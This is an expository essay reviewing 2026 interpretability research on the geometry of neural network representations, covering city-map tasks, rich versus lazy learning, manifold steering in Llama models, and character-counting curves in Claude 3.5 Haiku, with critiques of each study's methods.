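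In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random number as its name, and the training data contained answers computed from the cities' coordinates but not the coordinates themselves. One line gave the distance between cities 865 and 4879 as 769. The other tasks were to compute the angle between three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, or the compass direction from one city to another, and to determine whether a city lies inside a ring of others or whether two lines between cities cross.

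All seven tasks use the same map, but networks trained on different tasks arranged the cities differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet and the compass task separate clusters. In most cases, a linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates. To compare two networks, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This computes how similar each pair of cities is in each network, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. For networks trained on different single tasks, CKA was as low as 0.48. For networks trained on two tasks each, it was always above 0.84, even when the networks had no task in common.

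The single-task networks were also highly accurate on their own tasks, except for the crossing task, which a network could learn only alongside another task. Quite different geometries can therefore support similar performance. Performance can also improve with little change in geometry. In Park's plots, accuracy kept rising after the arrangement of the cities was essentially fixed, about 15 per cent of the way through training.

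### Adding new cities to the map

Park then trained a network on all seven tasks. Its first principal components showed a recognisable map of the world. Park next invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on one task that involved them. If fine-tuning places the new cities on the shared map, the network should also be able to answer the other six kinds of question about them.

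Training on angles improved answers on all the other tasks, while training on distances helped only with distances. Transfer from one task to another tended to be better when networks trained separately on the two tasks had similar geometry. This is close to a forecast for new tasks, because the similarity was measured in networks that had never seen Atlantis. But Park gives no correlation coefficient, and describes the relationship as partial in one place and weak in another. The seven tasks form 42 ordered pairs, but each task appears in 12 of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

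The distance task also interfered with learning from other tasks. Park expected training on Atlantis data from two tasks to help as much as the better of the two alone, but pairs that included distance helped less. To see where the network had put the new cities, Park trained a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the training had included distances. A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location was not the obstacle. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference.

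Park calls the findings correlational. The misplaced cities may cause the poor transfer, or training on distances may cause both problems separately. To find out, one could move the representations of the Atlantis cities to their correct places on the map by hand, then ask the model the other questions again. Only the distance task supports the broader claim that tasks with unusual geometry block new entries.

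### Rich and lazy learning

Brandon and colleagues changed only the size of a network's initial weights. Small initial weights lead to rich learning, in which training reshapes the hidden layer to suit the task, while large ones lead to lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point. The inputs were again two angles, each split into halves, and the task was to determine whether exactly one of the angles was in its upper half. Training left out a square patch of angle combinations, and only the rich networks gave correct answers in that patch.

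Rich networks also had a lower participation ratio than lazy networks, and sharp peaks of curvature near the centres of the halves. Lazy networks were mostly flat, with small random bumps. Networks with higher curvature therefore generalised better, the opposite of what Ye reported for neurons that respond to gratings.

The reason is that each angle enters the network as a cosine and a sine, but only the sign of the sine matters for the answer. Rich networks end up with weights close to zero on the cosines. The angles 30° and 150° have the same sine, 0.5, so they get nearly the same representation, and whatever the network learns at 30° also applies at 150°. In a lazy network, the cosines (0.87 and −0.87) keep the two representations apart, so what it learns at one angle transfers little to the other.

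Brandon and colleagues derived this difference for a simplified linear network on a related task. The cosines do not correlate with the correct answer, so under the paper's assumptions training leaves the weights on the cosines unchanged, whether they start small or large.

Dropping the cosines explains all three results, since it lowers the dimension, folds each circle and lets the network generalise. The training regime therefore seems to affect generalisation through the representation, but the participation ratio and the curvature may only be by-products. One could separate the regime from the representation by starting a network with large weights but giving it only the sines. If it answered correctly in the missing patch, the regime itself would not be the cause of generalisation.

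The advantage would disappear on a new task that required telling 30° from 150°, because rich networks have almost erased that difference.

### Manifold steering with days of the week

Changing how a network is trained changes much more than its geometry. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) instead uses steering, which changes a trained model's activations without changing its weights. The usual steering method adds a fixed vector to the activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the representations lie on a curve, this moves the activations off the curve.

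Their main model was the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest task, it answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Seven starting days and seven intervals give 49 prompts. The method has four steps:

1. *Fit a curve to the activations.* Record the last token's activations at layer 28 for each prompt and reduce them to 64 principal components. Average the prompts that have the same answer, then draw a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.
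2. *Fit a curve to the outputs.* Record the probability of each day, plus the total probability of all other words. Average these in the same way, take square roots and draw a second curve. After the square roots, ordinary distance measures how much two distributions differ.
3. *Compare distances.* Check whether days that are far apart along the first curve are also far apart along the second.
4. *Steer.* To move from Tuesday to Friday, pick 50 points along the activation curve, insert each into the model as it processes a prompt, and record the output probabilities. Repeat with 50 points on the chord, the straight line between the two averages.

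The outputs form a loop because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to the answer, such as Thursday and Saturday when the answer is Friday.

Distances along the two curves correlated at *r* = 0.99, compared with 0.89 when straight lines replaced the activation curve. Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order, from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Steering along a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any intended answer near the middle of the straight line.

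For example, if the seven days were equally spaced on a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre. It would be 0.8 from Wednesday and 1.2 from Sunday, on the far side, so it wouldn't clearly represent any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues call an output natural if it resembles those the model produces without steering. They measured the departure of an output *p* from the nearest point *q* on the output curve as

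−log Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ),

which is zero if the two are identical. They added this up along each path. On average across four tasks, the total was 2.8 times lower for the curve than for the chord.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 target distributions along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce them, starting from the chord. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve, although the search had no information about that curve. An *R*² of 1 would mean the path lay exactly on the activation curve.

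| Task | Correlation of distances (curve / straight line) | Departure from natural outputs (curve / chord) | *R*² in the reverse test (search result / chord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

### Problems with the comparison

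Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's entire activation at that layer when steering along the chord, but when steering along the curve they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the gain in naturalness may therefore come from keeping the rest rather than from following the curve. A fairer comparison would follow the chord within the same 64 components. This difference in method is unlikely to explain the jumps between days, though, which the geometry predicts.

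The highest correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the points for letters and ages. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps in between, so any two curves through the same 91 ages in the same order will give similar distances. Even if the steps varied independently, with a standard deviation of half their average length, the two sets of distances would correlate at about 0.98. Repeating the analysis with the ages in a random order would show how much of the 0.999 depends on the model. This objection is weaker for weekdays and months, where the positions along the curve came from the activations.

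The reverse test has a similar weakness. Its *R*² measures only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so a path could stray in other directions without lowering the score. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on activations of unusual length, to keep it from finding a shortcut. The need for this penalty suggests that activations off the curve can produce much the same outputs.

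Finally, layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the activations may mostly encode the answer the model is about to give. That would make a match with the outputs less surprising than a match at an early layer.

### Grids and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a structure that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned unrelated nouns to the 25 positions of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a list of 2,048 nouns, produced by wandering between neighbouring positions. From the list alone, the model can learn which nouns are neighbours. The researchers fitted a curved sheet, instead of a curve, to the activations. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted row but not the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

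Distances on the activation sheet correlated with distances on the output sheet at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. The grid is a novel task for the model because it is defined only in the prompt, but the researchers fitted the sheet to activations from the same grid, so the task is not novel for the steering method.

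The video test used a small network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley. When the researchers moved the activations along a curve fitted to the car's position, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly uphill. When they moved them along a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. The correlation between distances was 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for this test from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve, instead of taking them from the network. This built in some agreement, so the predicted frames are better evidence than the correlations.

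### Steering a predicted distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a task in which steering can have a measurable side effect. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's representations traced a curved path.

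Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 shifted the predicted mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Following the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100. Steering with the weights of linear probes had the same side effect when the direction was fixed. Using a direction that changed with the mean avoided this, but only between about 300 and 500.

A wider spread can also occur naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the model also left the curve of constant spread when it moved from one mean to the other on its own. Which path counts as natural depends on whether we compare it with the model's settled predictions or with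 the way the model changes its predictions.

Two of their results test the geometry on data that was not used to fit it. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 also distinguished nearby pairs, such as 350 and 400, but was less accurate for pairs farther away. One would expect this on a curved path, because the direction that separates neighbouring points changes along it.

The second test was whether two separately measured curves, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation, could predict the representations of new combinations. For example, the prediction for a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 150 starts at the point for 500 and 100, then adds the shift measured when only the mean changes and the shift measured when only the standard deviation changes. The predicted points did not match the actual ones. The mean and standard deviation seem to interact, so the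 two curves were not enough to predict the representations of their combinations.

### Counting characters

Steering a model's final answer doesn't show whether the model uses curved geometry in its intermediate calculations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one does. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains.

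Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisted curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. The curve has intrinsic dimension one, but they argue that its rippling shape in a few dimensions is a useful compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while a straight line would make it hard to tell neighbouring counts apart.

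The model uses this curve to calculate how many characters are left in the line. It has a similar curve for the line's width, and some attention components rotate one curve to align with the other at a fixed offset, so the two match best when a certain number of characters are left. The model represents the characters left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

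Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's prediction errors where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. The second intervention used a line with 42 characters so far, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the limit of 50. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for another count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line.

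Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the counting and cause errors in the model's estimate of its position. This comes closer to predicting behaviour on new inputs than the steering results do. But finding the sequences required knowing which components read the curve and what they respond to, and the curve's dimension and curvature alone would not have been enough.

### Training towards an ideal shape

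In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve behaviour by training the geometry itself. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with totals up to 96 (June counts as 6, so this total is 10). Earlier research had found that the model represents numbers as positions on circles of several sizes. On a circle with a period of ten, for example, 3 and 13 share a position. The model's actual positions only approximate this pattern, so they trained small LoRA corrections to pull them towards perfectly spaced points. They did not train on whether the model's answers were correct.

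They trained on totals up to 24. Accuracy over all the questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, about the same as the 71.9 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Most of the improvement must have come on totals outside the training range, which made up 864 of the 1,074 questions. The trained model must have answered at least 67 per cent of these correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the others. The original model was always right for totals up to 12, so it can have answered at most 38 per cent of the questions outside that range correctly.

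This resembles a held-out test, but the corrected circles may not have caused the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the trained model's positions on the circles into the original model, accuracy barely changed, at 37.3 per cent. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so training towards the ideal shape evidently changed something else that mattered more. They also reported the best of many versions of the method, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

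They repeated the experiment on line breaks, using an ideal version of the curve for counting characters. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. The two methods performed nearly equally well once the model had seen five or more examples of lines with the right width.

### A held-out test for steering

The steering experiments show that moving activations along a fitted curve changes behaviour in an orderly way within one task, but they do not predict behaviour on another. In the weekday experiment, the researchers even took the steering prompts from the same 49 they used to fit the curve. The concepts were also unusually convenient, because days, ages and letters have a known order and the answer is the concept itself. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as harder cases, for which nobody yet knows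 the right shape.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, developed a version of steering that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order, and tested it on four arithmetic tasks. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions that draw nearby activations back towards them. Steering based on these regions switched a model between English and Chinese better than steering with a fixed strength. Both methods still need to be tested by fixing the geometry on one task and using it to make predictions about another.

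A researcher could fit the weekday curve to the 49 addition questions and then freeze it. The new tasks might be counting backwards from a day, or reading a story and working out when a shop will reopen. Before running them, the researcher would write down two predictions. The first is that steering along the frozen curve will change the answers to the new questions in the same order. This could easily fail, because a curve fitted to one kind of question may miss the activations for another. In a larger Llama model, Wurgaft and colleagues found that adding 1 to 5 days and adding 16 to 20 days produced separate loops.

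The second prediction would be about the errors a model makes without steering. If Saturday and Sunday are unusually close together on a model's curve, the model should confuse them more often than it confuses Tuesday and Wednesday. The researcher would repeat this with several models and check whether each model's own curve predicts its errors better than another model's curve does. The curve would also have to predict errors better than the distance between days in the calendar does, because anyone can guess without looking at activations that a model will mistake Tuesday for Wednesday more often than for Saturday.
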